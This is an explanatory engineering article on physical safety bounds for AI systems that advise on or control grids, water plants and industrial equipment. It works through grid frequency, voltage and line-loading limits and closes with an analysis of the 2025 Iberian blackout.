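# Safety bounds for AI control of power grids, water systems and industrial machinery: physics-based invariants and their limits

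## What a safety bound is and where AI sits in infrastructure control

A safety bound is a condition on a physical process that a controller must keep true, such as the water in a tank staying below the overflow or the frequency of a power grid staying within a narrow band. Engineers wrote such conditions long before plants used machine learning, mostly to guard against ordinary problems such as a stuck valve or a tired operator. Interest in them has grown because software that learns from data or generates text is now used to advise on running grids, waterworks and factories, and in some places it controls the equipment directly. Nobody can list in advance everything such software will do, but a bound limits what any command can do to the plant, regardless of what produced it.

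### The layers of a control system

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, networks and devices that monitor and drive physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Engineers usually describe OT with the Purdue Model, which has numbered levels running from the equipment up to the company's business network.

Level 0 consists of the field devices: a water-level sensor, flow meters on the pipes and a motorised valve on the inlet. Level 1 holds the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads the sensors, runs its program and sends commands to the valve and the pump in a short, repeating cycle. The program keeps the water near a setpoint, or target value, of perhaps 3.5 metres. The setpoint comes from level 2, the supervisory software, where an operator watches several tanks on a screen and may raise it to 4 metres before the morning peak. Level 3 covers the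 whole site and includes the archive of past readings, called a historian. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the utility plans its budget and sends bills.

The level at which an AI system operates determines how many people and controllers can stop a bad output before it reaches the equipment. A poor forecast at level 4 goes through a planner and an operator before anything moves, while a bad output inside the PLC turns the valve in the same cycle. Supervisory software that can only change setpoints falls between these two cases. The PLC may reject a setpoint of 6 metres for a 5-metre tank, but only if someone programmed that check.

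Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, which is separate from this stack. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only job is to bring the process to a safe state. On the tank, it would be a switch fixed high on the wall, a small logic unit and a second shut-off valve. When the water touches the switch, the second valve closes, whatever the PLC is commanding. The system takes no setpoints and isn't used to save energy. Because it is separate, a broken level sensor that gives the PLC false readings does not affect the high switch. An abrupt shutdown stops production and can strain equipment, so engineers normally set the bounds for everyday control well inside the point at which the safety system acts.

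### What AI does at each layer

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) has the most complete official table of AI uses by layer, including both established and potential uses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries.

| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses that CISA lists |
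|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, other actuators | Source of training data; readings that reveal large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory software, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
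| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management systems | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; threat detection across OT and IT data |

Predictive models thus belong mainly to levels 0 to 3, and language models to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. The agencies advise almost categorically against letting language models make safety decisions in OT, because these models can fabricate plausible but false data. Most entries in the table are predictive uses, and none is a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward.

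Such controllers already run real equipment. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) installed several reinforcement-learning agents that directly control acid gas removal, the step that strips corrosive gases out of natural gas with an amine solution. The company trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to its control system at the plant so that the existing safety functions stayed in use. It reports 10 to 15% lower amine and steam use and about 5% lower power use. These are the vendor's initial figures, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

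*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. Every 180 seconds the agent picks one of three actions for each of four devices (two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store), which gives 81 possible combinations. The agent works at the supervisory level, while the PLC below it still sequences the pumps and valves and regulates temperature. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C in production mode), the old rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range. The agent ran stably on the real network but performed markedly worse there than in simulation.

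Reinforcement learning can also be used at a lower level of control. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) reports on an agent that replaces the speed controller on a heavy loading machine, which is usually a PID controller, the standard feedback method in industry. The agent was not trained on the machine itself. When both controllers had to follow a speed command that rose and fell every 12.6 seconds, the agent lagged by about 1.3 seconds and the PID controller by 3.8 seconds. But replacing the PID controller means that no conventional speed controller remains beneath the agent to moderate a bad command.

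Honeywell (2026) instead targets the operator's job. In a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, its AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal conditions. In several pilots, the platform's predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm. Honeywell does not say whether the agents are language models, or which actions they may take without approval. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, says AI is generally moving from supporting roles into the control loop, with some operators exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms and for mining. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for such systems, and gives no count of installations. None of these accounts describes a language model that itself sets a valve or a breaker.

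Much industrial AI only advises. Evonik simulated more than a million operating scenarios for its chemical plants in Marl and Antwerp, trained fast models on the results and put the recommendations on a dashboard. The human operator decides what to do, and steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. The agents in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* likewise detect problems and help plant staff fix them. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) gives a technical reason for limiting AI to advice. Its simulator learned from records of normal operation, not from experiments on the plant, so its predictions of what an action would do are learned associations and may not reflect cause and effect. The paper therefore proposes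 the simulator for screening scenarios, with operator review as a required step.

If an operator accepts every recommendation an AI makes, the AI in effect controls the plant, only more slowly. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can miss the problems it misses and lose the skill to run the plant manually. Safety bounds on the plant are therefore useful whether the AI gives advice or controls equipment directly.

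Public evidence suggests that power companies use AI mostly to predict and plan. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that demand forecasting and setting maintenance priorities were among the main applications. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* describes the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy using AI to speed up parts of the process for connecting new plants, which involve paperwork and studies rather than grid operation. That may change, as the US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Regulators do not have a full picture of how utilities use AI. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days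 to file an inventory of every AI system they use, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

Water treatment is closer to direct control, though the evidence is early. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* describes a project that will test machine-learning control of disinfectant dosing at full scale in a water reclamation plant. The project had no results when it was announced in August 2026. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* describes a commercial product for water and wastewater plants that works alongside the existing controls and keeps learning while the plant runs.

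### Three things called invariants

Engineers use "invariant" to mean three different things, so a promise that a system "enforces physical invariants" means little until one knows which meaning is intended. The town's tank is again the example here, with a floor area of 100 square metres and an overflow at 5 metres.

A balance relation is an equation that holds because of a conservation law. For the tank it is

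$$\frac{dV}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}},$$

where $V$ is the stored volume and the two $q$ terms are the flows in and out. If 300 cubic metres enter in an hour and 200 leave, the tank gains 100 and the level rises by one metre. No command can break this. For the same reason the balance protects nobody by itself: a tank that is spilling over obeys it exactly, with the spill counted as outflow. Its use is in checking data. When the meters show a gain of 100 cubic metres and the level sensor shows no rise, an instrument is wrong, water is leaking, or someone is tampering with the readings.

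An operating limit is a threshold that people choose for a measured quantity, such as a maximum water level of 4.5 metres. The half metre of margin is a judgement, and a more cautious engineer might choose a limit of 4.3 metres. The water will still rise past the limit if the inlet stays open long enough.

An invariant region is a set of states within which the available controls can keep the system indefinitely, under all the disturbances that the engineers have assumed. Suppose that a water tank has an operating limit of 4.5 metres, that its inlet valve takes ten minutes to close, and that the town's demand, not the controller, determines how much water flows out. If the level is 4.49 metres and rising at a metre an hour, every reading is still within limits, but the tank is already outside the invariant region because enough water will enter while the valve closes to raise the level above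 4.5 metres.

The region's boundary has to be computed from the valve's speed and the largest inflow and smallest outflow assumed. A slower valve shrinks the region, even though the limit stays at 4.5 metres. If there is no valve, the supply is steady and demand can drop to zero, no region is left and no controller can guarantee the limit.

Confusing an operating limit with an invariant region is a serious mistake because the safeguard may then act too late. The Darmstadt fallback acts on an operating limit, returning control to the rule-based controller after the buffer temperature has left its range. This is probably good enough for a heat store that warms and cools slowly. On the tank, the same design with its threshold at the overflow level would not act until water was already spilling.

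### Why engineers turn to bounds, and what they must ask of one

A bound is attractive because an engineer can check it without understanding the AI. Checking that the water is below 4.5 metres only requires comparing a level sensor's reading with that limit, whether the controller is a neural network, a language model or a person at a keyboard. The alternative, looking inside the model, is not currently dependable for this purpose. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate for OT. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A bound also stays valid when the model changes. If a controller keeps learning after installation, last month's tests no longer describe the current program, but the 4.5-metre limit still applies because the tank still overflows at 5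 metres.

The engineer no longer has to understand the AI but has to understand the plant rather well. Comparing the tank's present level with a limit takes no theory, but deciding whether the tank can still be kept within safe limits after the next command requires a model of the tank, the valve and the demand.

Whoever sets a bound, or has to judge someone else's, therefore faces four questions, and the Darmstadt heating network raises all of them.

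1. Is it the right quantity? The fallback watches the middle of the buffer tank and tolerates 45 °C there, while the factory's production needs 70 °C at the top. The network can stay within its bound and still deliver water that is too cold.

2. Can it be kept? To spare the heat and power units, the software stops the agent from switching one off during its first three hours of running. That rule saves wear, and it also takes away one means of halting a rise in temperature.

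3. Can it be measured? Each heat store has three temperature sensors, and because hot water settles in layers above cold, Lademann and colleagues note that nobody can tell accurately how much heat a store holds.

4. Can it be proved? Any proof, and any test in simulation, is about a model of the plant. The model here missed the measured electrical energy by 6% and the gas by 5% over two days, and several of its fitted parameters ended up at the very edge of the range the modellers had allowed, which points to an error in the model or in the measurements.

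## Choosing bounds for a power grid: frequency, voltage and line loading

Engineers largely agree that a power grid needs bounds on its frequency, the voltage at each substation and the current in each line. Choosing the form of each limit is harder, because equipment can tolerate a large deviation for a fraction of a second and a small one for half an hour. Most grid limits therefore combine a size with a duration, and a controller that only compares the latest reading with a threshold will apply them incorrectly.

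### Why frequency shows the balance of power

Conventional power stations generate electricity by spinning heavy rotors, and on an interconnected grid these rotors turn in step. Their common speed sets the grid's frequency, nominally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The wires store almost no energy, so when customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the rotors' kinetic energy and they slow down. When there is too much generation, they speed up. Frequency therefore reflects imbalances between supply and demand, roughly as the water level in the town's tank does.

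The balance relation behind this is the swing equation. In words, the rate of change of frequency equals the power imbalance times the nominal frequency, divided by twice the inertia constant times the system rating:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\Delta P \, f_0}{2 H S}$$

Here $\Delta P$ is generation minus demand, $f_0$ is the nominal frequency and $S$ is the combined rating of the connected machines. The inertia constant $H$ is the number of seconds the rotors could supply full rated power from their kinetic energy alone. The factor of 2 appears because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so slowing the rotors by 1% releases about 2% of their energy.

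If a 1 GW power station fails on a 40 GW, 50 Hz system with an inertia constant of 5 seconds, the frequency falls at 1 × 50 / (2 × 5 × 40) = 0.125 Hz per second. If the operator can tolerate a drop of 0.8 Hz, the frequency reaches that limit in 6.4 seconds without any response. With half the inertia, it falls at 0.25 Hz per second and reaches the limit in 3.2 seconds.

Inertia is falling on many grids because solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, which are power electronics with no rotor locked to the grid's frequency. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, try to compensate with a neural network that briefly draws extra power from the spinning rotors of wind turbines. That power adds a term to $\Delta P$ in the swing equation. The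 design requires the frequency to stay within its limits at every time step, but only for disturbances inside a set chosen in advance. In simulations with several turbines, the paper describes the deviations as "close to" the limits, which is weaker than staying inside them.

Reserves take time to arrive, and that time has to suit the size of the grid. If reserve power rises steadily and covers the whole loss after $T$ seconds, the average imbalance over that period is half the initial one. On the 40 GW system the frequency then drops by 0.125 × $T$ / 2 before it levels out: about 0.6 Hz for a 10-second reserve, and 1.9 Hz for a 30-second one. The EU's guideline on transmission system operation, in the 2017 text on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, allows 30 seconds in Continental Europe but only 10 in Great Britain, which it then still covered. The longer time is tolerable on a very large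 grid. A 300 GW system with the same inertia constant that loses 3 GW starts falling at 0.05 Hz per second, and a 30-second reserve holds the drop to 0.75 Hz. (This arithmetic is slightly pessimistic, since many motors draw less power as they slow.)

### Frequency bands and automatic load disconnection

The 0.8 Hz margin in the example is the real one for Continental Europe. The EU guideline has several nested limits there:

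- The frequency should normally stay within 0.05 Hz of 50 Hz, and may spend at most 15,000 minutes a year outside that band.
- After a disturbance it may deviate by at most 0.8 Hz momentarily and 0.2 Hz once it has settled.
- Operators have 15 minutes to restore it.

In 2025 the Continental European grid spent 13,922 minutes, or nearly ten days, outside its normal frequency band and still met its target, according to the *LFC Annual Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Software that treated 49.95 Hz as a hard minimum would have reported a breach or, worse, intervened thousands of times while the grid was working as intended. The smaller Irish grid has a normal band four times as wide, so 49.95 Hz is not a universal physical limit.

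A momentary drop of 0.8 Hz takes the frequency to 49.2 Hz, just above the 49.0 Hz at which relays begin to disconnect customers automatically. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires Continental Europe to disconnect 5% of demand at 49.0 Hz and a cumulative 45% by 48.0 Hz, in at least six steps. Its values for Great Britain start at 48.8 Hz and reach 50%. Customers are disconnected before generators because each generator lost would enlarge the deficit and make the frequency fall faster.

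The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory grid standards, specifies the outcome and leaves the steps to regional planners. Under NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a planner has to show in simulation that when generation falls short of load by up to 25%, the frequency stays above a prescribed curve for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. Québec has an exception that lets the frequency settle at 59.0 Hz. Its planners lowered the limit because they found that holding to 59.3 Hz would mean cutting off customers often without making the grid any more reliable.

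According to Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards in Texas, the grid must stop the fall in frequency at or above 59.3 Hz within about six seconds of a sudden loss of 2,750 MW. This is more useful to a controller designer than the 59.3 Hz threshold alone, because the designer also needs the size of the disturbance to work out how much reserve to hold.

An AI controller's everyday limits should be set well short of the point at which the load-disconnection relays act, as with the high switch on the water tank.

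### Ride-through: how long a deviation may last

Generators have their own protection and disconnect when conditions threaten to damage them. Regulators therefore set ride-through requirements, which oblige a plant to stay connected through a deviation of a given size for a given time. NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* has the following frequency limits for large solar, battery and modern wind plants on 60 Hz grids:

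| Frequency | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 61.8 Hz | None; the plant may disconnect |
| Above 61.2 and up to 61.8 Hz | 299 seconds |
| 58.8 to 61.2 Hz | No time limit |
| From 57.0 to below 58.8 Hz | 299 seconds |
| Below 57.0 Hz | None; the plant may disconnect |

The 299 seconds are cumulative over any ten minutes. Whoever controls the grid has to read the table in reverse: once the time has run out, the plants are entitled to leave. To be sure of keeping them through a low-frequency event, the controller must satisfy

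$$f(t) \ge 57.0 \quad \text{and} \quad \int_{t-600}^{t} \mathbf{1}[f(s) < 58.8]\, ds \le 299,$$

where the integral simply counts the seconds below 58.8 Hz during the last ten minutes.

Suppose the frequency stays at 58.5 Hz for 200 seconds, recovers to 59.5 Hz for 100 seconds and then drops to 58.5 Hz again. The allowance runs out 99 seconds into the second dip. The controller can't detect this from the latest reading, since 58.5 Hz was acceptable a moment earlier, and neither dip was too long on its own. The bound applies to the whole trajectory, so the controller needs a timer that keeps its value between dips.

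NERC's standard has plants calculate frequency over a period, typically three to six cycles, and bars control settings based on single-point readings. Switching a line can shift the phase of the voltage by, say, 25 degrees without changing the rotors' speed. An instrument that measured over only one cycle would register that shift as an error of about 4 Hz, and a plant that relied on it would disconnect unnecessarily. The standard also requires plants to stay connected while the frequency changes at up to 5 Hz per second, averaged over at least a tenth of a second.

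Not every plant meets the curve. *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), the order in which the US federal energy regulator, FERC, approved the standard, lets existing plants with documented hardware limitations claim exemptions until the owner replaces the hardware. A controller that relies on the published curve could therefore lose some of its generation sooner than the curve indicates. The rules are also changing. The standard's effective date was October 1, 2026, according to *IBRWG Update* (2026) from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. By then, a revised version had passed its final ballot (Henry, *August 2026 NERC Update*, 2026), and NERC had published guidance on enforcement discretion for the original.

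Europe's 2016 connection code for generators uses longer times. In Continental Europe, a generator must stay connected indefinitely between 49 and 51 Hz and for at least 30 minutes between 47.5 and 48.5 Hz. The European Commission's *Establishing a network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), a draft from July 2026, would replace this code. Giner Folqués, in *Wind & Solar Track*, expects the new code to enter into force by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

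Large consumers can upset the balance too. Henry reports that on July 22, 2026, the US utility Dominion lost about 3.8 GW of data-centre demand after a fault that the protection equipment had cleared as expected. The same loss on the 40 GW example system, which is far smaller than the grid Dominion belongs to, would push the frequency up at almost 0.5 Hz per second. In August NERC was still working towards ride-through criteria for such loads, so for now a controller can't assume that demand will stay connected through a voltage dip.

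### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency is practically the same across a grid, but voltage differs from one substation to the next. Voltage can be low in a city and too high at a wind farm 200 kilometres away. On high-voltage lines, it depends mostly on reactive power.

In an AC circuit, voltage and current rise and fall as waves. Where the waves line up, power flows steadily in one direction and does useful work; this is real power, in megawatts. Motors and transformers also need magnetic fields, which take energy from the grid in one part of each cycle and give it back in the next. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power and measure it in megavars. It does no net work, but the current that carries it still heats the lines and lowers the voltage along the way. The approximate voltage drop along a line is

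$$\Delta V \approx \frac{R P + X Q}{V},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the real and reactive power delivered, $R$ is the line's resistance and $X$ its reactance, the opposition that comes from its own magnetic field. On a high-voltage line $X$ is often about ten times $R$.

Consider a line with $R$ = 0.01 and $X$ = 0.10 that delivers $P$ = 0.6 and $Q$ = 0.5, all in per unit (p.u.), or fractions of a nominal value. The real power lowers the voltage by 0.006 and the reactive power lowers it by 0.05, so a sending voltage of 1.00 falls to about 0.94 at the far end. If the operator switches on a capacitor bank there to supply the reactive power locally, the voltage recovers to about 0.99. Building more power stations at the near end would barely raise the far-end voltage.

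Those capacitors also become less effective as the voltage falls. Their output is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at 0.90 p.u. they deliver only 81% of their rating, just when the controller needs them more. A substation at 0.92 p.u. can therefore satisfy its operating limit and still lie outside the invariant region. High voltage is also dangerous. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the voltage rose above its limits.

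Voltage also has no equivalent of the 6.4 seconds, because it lacks the inertia that makes a rotor take time to slow down. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026), a paper on barrier functions for grids, therefore treats frequency as a state that evolves and voltage as a value that the network equations fix at each instant. When a line trips, the voltage can jump across a limit before any supervisory software receives a new measurement, so the margin has to be in place beforehand.

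The paper limits voltage to 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. and frequency deviation to 0.5 Hz either way, and gives no durations. These limits are reasonable for a test but aren't the rules of any particular grid. In Continental Europe, the EU guideline permits 0.90 to 1.05 p.u. at connection points between 300 and 400 kV, and 0.90 to 1.118 p.u. between 110 and 300 kV. The 1.118 figure is 123 divided by 110, because manufacturers build standard equipment for 110 kV networks to withstand 123 kV. The 1.05 limit gives 420 kV on a 400 kV network, which is also a standard equipment rating. The upper limits therefore come from insulation. The lower limit depends more on judgement about how much voltage customers' equipment needs and how close the grid may come to collapse.

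A per-unit limit also depends on its base voltage. Some countries call their 400 kV network 380 kV, and an engineer who enters 380 kV as the base lowers a ceiling of 1.05 per unit from 420 kV to 399 kV.

Voltage has ride-through times of its own, and they are much shorter than those for frequency. NERC sets these for inverter-based plants:

| Voltage (p.u.) | Wind plants | Solar, batteries and others |
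|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | May disconnect | May disconnect |
| Above 1.10 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Above 1.05 | 1,800 s | 1,800 s |
| 0.90 to 1.05 | No time limit | No time limit |
| Below 0.90 | 3 s | 6 s |
| Below 0.70 | 2.5 s | 3 s |
| Below 0.50 | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Below 0.25 | 0.16 s | 0.32 s |

For severe deviations, the time limits apply to the total duration within any ten-second window, and a plant may disconnect after more than four separate deviations in that window. A grid that suffers five brief dips within ten seconds can therefore lose plants even if each dip is short enough on its own. A line that repeatedly reconnects onto a fallen tree might cause such dips.

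Separate limits on voltage and frequency can allow combinations that overheat transformers. The magnetic flux in a transformer's core depends on voltage divided by frequency, and too much flux overheats the core. NERC's load-shedding standard allows this ratio to exceed 1.10 p.u. for at most 45 seconds and 1.18 p.u. for at most two. At 1.05 p.u. voltage and 57 Hz, which is 0.95 p.u. frequency, the ratio is 1.105. That voltage alone is acceptable indefinitely and that frequency alone for 299 seconds, but the combination is acceptable for only 45 seconds. The standard also requires transmission owners to switch capacitors and other equipment automatically where the planner's scheme calls for it, because disconnecting customers to restore the frequency can push the voltage too high.

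Frequency and voltage control also share the same inverter capacity. An inverter has a maximum current, so a 100 MVA plant producing 95 MW can supply only about 31 megavars of reactive power. To supply 60 megavars, it must cut real power to 80 MW, which lowers the frequency. During a deep voltage dip, NERC's default is to give reactive power priority, and the plant then has one second after the voltage recovers to restore its real power. A safety filter with separate rules for frequency and voltage needs a similar order of priority, because there can be times when no command satisfies both.

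### Line loading and the loss of any one element

Current heats a line. As the metal warms it expands and sags towards the trees and roads below, and prolonged overheating permanently weakens aluminium. The physical limit is therefore a temperature, but most lines have no thermometer along their length. Engineers convert the temperature into a current by balancing the heat that the current and the sun put in against the heat that wind and radiation carry away:

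$$I_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{q_{\text{wind}} + q_{\text{radiation}} - q_{\text{sun}}}{R}}$$

Each $q$ is heat per metre of line at the maximum permitted temperature, and $R$ is now the resistance per metre. The physics is sound, but the rating depends on assumed weather. A rating that assumes a light breeze on a hot day is lower than necessary in a winter gale and too high on a hotter day with no wind. Some operators now recalculate ratings from measured weather, which gains capacity but also makes the bound depend on weather instruments.

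Planning software often works in megawatts instead of amperes, which can introduce another error. At 400 kV, a rating of 2,000 A corresponds to 1,386 MVA. If the voltage sags to 0.95 p.u., the same current carries only 1,316 MVA, so a controller that still enforces the 1,386 MVA limit can overload the line by 5%.

The safe loading of a line also depends on its recent history, because lines warm slowly. Suppose a line can safely run up to 40 °C above the air temperature, and settles at that limit when carrying its rated current. Suppose also that the temperature rise is proportional to the square of the current, and that the line responds with a time constant of ten minutes. At 120% of rated current, the line would eventually settle 57.6 °C above the air temperature. It would reach the 40 °C limit after about nine minutes if it had been carrying 60% of its rated current, but in under four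 minutes if it had been carrying 90%. Operators use this delay by giving lines a higher emergency rating for a limited time, but the rating is safe only if the line starts no hotter than assumed.

The delay is useful when equipment fails. Grid operators follow a single-failure criterion, usually written N-1, which requires the system to stay within its limits after losing any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. For example, two identical lines into a city, each rated at 1,000 MW, could together carry 2,000 MW. But if one trips, the other takes the whole load, so the safe total is 1,000 MW. With the emergency rating just described, the operator could allow 1,200 MW. Each line would normally carry 60% of its rating, and if one failed, the other would carry 120% for about nine minutes while generators in the city increased output or some customers disconnected. If these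 measures take fifteen minutes, the limit goes back to 1,000 MW.

In a real network the flow from a lost line spreads over many others. Operators estimate it with

$$F_\ell + d_{\ell k} F_k \le F_\ell^{\max} \quad \text{for every line } \ell \text{ and every possible loss } k,$$

where $F_\ell$ is the present flow on line $\ell$ and $d_{\ell k}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that would move onto it. A grid with 1,000 lines has about a million of these conditions. No meter can check them, because they concern flows that have not happened. Someone has to compute them from a model of the network, and an unrecorded open switch makes the answers wrong. The formula also leaves out voltage, which needs a fuller calculation of each case.

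The N-1 criterion treats failures as separate events because two unrelated breakdowns within a few minutes are rare. This is a greater weakness when software runs many devices, because one program can move them all together. For example, a program in charge of 30 batteries of 100 MW each could switch them all from full discharge to full charge, changing the balance by 6 GW without any battery exceeding its own limits. On the 40 GW example system, the frequency would then fall at 0.75 Hz per second and use up the 0.8 Hz margin in about one second. The list of failures should therefore include the controller, and the total power it can shift at once should not exceed the loss that the reserves cover.

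The table below sets out the main bounds; CE stands for Continental Europe and NA for North America.

| Quantity | Limit | Time scale | Where measured | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, normal band | CE: 49.95 to 50.05 Hz, at most 15,000 minutes a year outside | Minutes to a year | Anywhere on the grid | Convention |
| Frequency, momentary deviation | CE: 0.8 Hz | Seconds | Anywhere on the grid | Convention, to stay clear of load disconnection; physics sets the speed of the fall |
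| Frequency, load disconnection | CE: starts at 49.0 Hz, 45% of demand by 48.0 Hz | Seconds | Relays at substations | Convention, coordinated with generators' tolerance |
| Frequency ride-through, inverter plants | NA: 58.8 to 61.2 Hz indefinitely; 299 s out to 57.0 or 61.8 Hz | Ten-minute window | Grid side of the plant's main transformer | Equipment design |
| Voltage | CE, 300 to 400 kV: 0.90 to 1.05 p.u. | Fractions of a second to half an hour | Each connection point | Equipment design at the top; convention and the physics of collapse at the bottom |
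| Voltage divided by frequency | NA: 1.10 p.u. for 45 s, 1.18 p.u. for 2 s | Seconds | Generators and their transformers | Equipment design |
| Line loading | Current that brings the conductor to its maximum temperature | Minutes | Current at the line's ends; temperature usually inferred | Physics and conductor design, with assumed weather |
| Loss of any one element | Every limit still met afterwards | Recomputed as conditions change | Nowhere; computed from a network model | Convention |

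## How grid limits failed in the Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because their voltage rose too high. It was Europe's first blackout of this kind and its most severe in over 20 years, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, the entire load of both countries.

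The 49-member panel of representatives from grid operators and regulators lists no AI controller among the causes. The blackout is therefore evidence about limits and protection equipment, not about how an AI would behave, although an AI controller on that grid would have operated under the same limits.

### From oscillations to collapse

The day was sunny, and Spain was exporting up to 5 GW. Much of its wind and solar output came from the south-west. Voltage on the 400 kV network became more variable from about 09:00. Shortly after 10:30 it briefly came close to 435 kV in one part of the network, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

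For five minutes from 12:03, power flows and voltages swung back and forth 0.63 times a second. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes this to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. At 12:19 a slower swing began, about once every five seconds, with the grids in Iberia and eastern Europe swinging in opposite directions. Operators reconnected ten 400 kV lines and reduced exports to France. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

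These measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. Each line carried less power and so produced a larger surplus of reactive power, which the disconnected reactors could no longer absorb.

The table follows the panel's timeline as reported in Modern Power Systems, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Power lost | Voltage on the 400 kV grid |
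|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; small wind and solar units ramp down or disconnect | 208 MW from small units; net demand also rises by 317 MW | Below 420 kV at the start, then rising |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking several plants with it | 355 MW | 417.9 kV at the transformer |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW | About 430 to 435 kV |
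| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW | Passes 435 kV |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load disconnection begins | Many further generators | Rising sharply in the south |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips on low frequency | | |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France trip | | |
| 12:33:24 | The DC link to France trips and the system collapses | Everything | Collapses |

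By 12:33:18 Spain was short by more than 2.5 GW, counting the rise in net demand but not the 500 MW reduction by large plants. The DC link kept exporting to France almost to the end because operators had switched it to constant power as one of the measures against the oscillations.

### What frequency and voltage limits would have shown

Frequency gave almost no warning because Iberia was still synchronized with the rest of Continental Europe until 12:33:19, and rotors across the continent shared the shortfall. On the 300 GW example grid used earlier, losing 2.5 GW at once would make the frequency fall at only about 0.04 Hz per second. A monitor would probably have shown a modest dip before 12:33:18, and Continental Europe's frequency is outside its normal band for nearly ten days a year anyway.

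Frequency fell steeply between 12:33:18 and 12:33:21, as the voltage surge disconnected more generators. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that it dropped to 48 Hz, well below the 49.0 Hz at which automatic load disconnection must start. Apart from the earlier oscillations, little would have triggered a controller with only a frequency bound until two or three seconds before the lines to France opened.

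When the voltage went out of bounds depends on which limit is used. Part of the Spanish grid exceeded the usual European ceiling of 420 kV at 10:30, two hours before the collapse, and the voltage passed that level again in the 19 seconds between the Granada and Badajoz disconnections. It exceeded Spain's own ceiling of 435 kV at some point between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18, at most about three seconds before Iberia began to lose synchronism, which is too little time for an operator to do anything useful.

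Neither ceiling would have caught the first large disconnection, since the Granada transformer tripped with the transmission grid at 417.9 kV.

The overvoltage did not count as a violation on Europe's official scale for grid incidents. According to a passage of the final report reproduced on the blog gruizlegal (2026), the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 p.u. for 16 seconds, and the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations did not violate any criterion either. The grid failed in less time than the limit allowed, although a limit with a duration is sensible for equipment that heats up slowly.

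### Why each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest

Many of the generators that overvoltage relays disconnected on 28 April were absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), whose current version draws on the final report, states that the Granada plants were delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars. The relay that disconnected them protected the equipment behind it but also removed that absorption from the grid.

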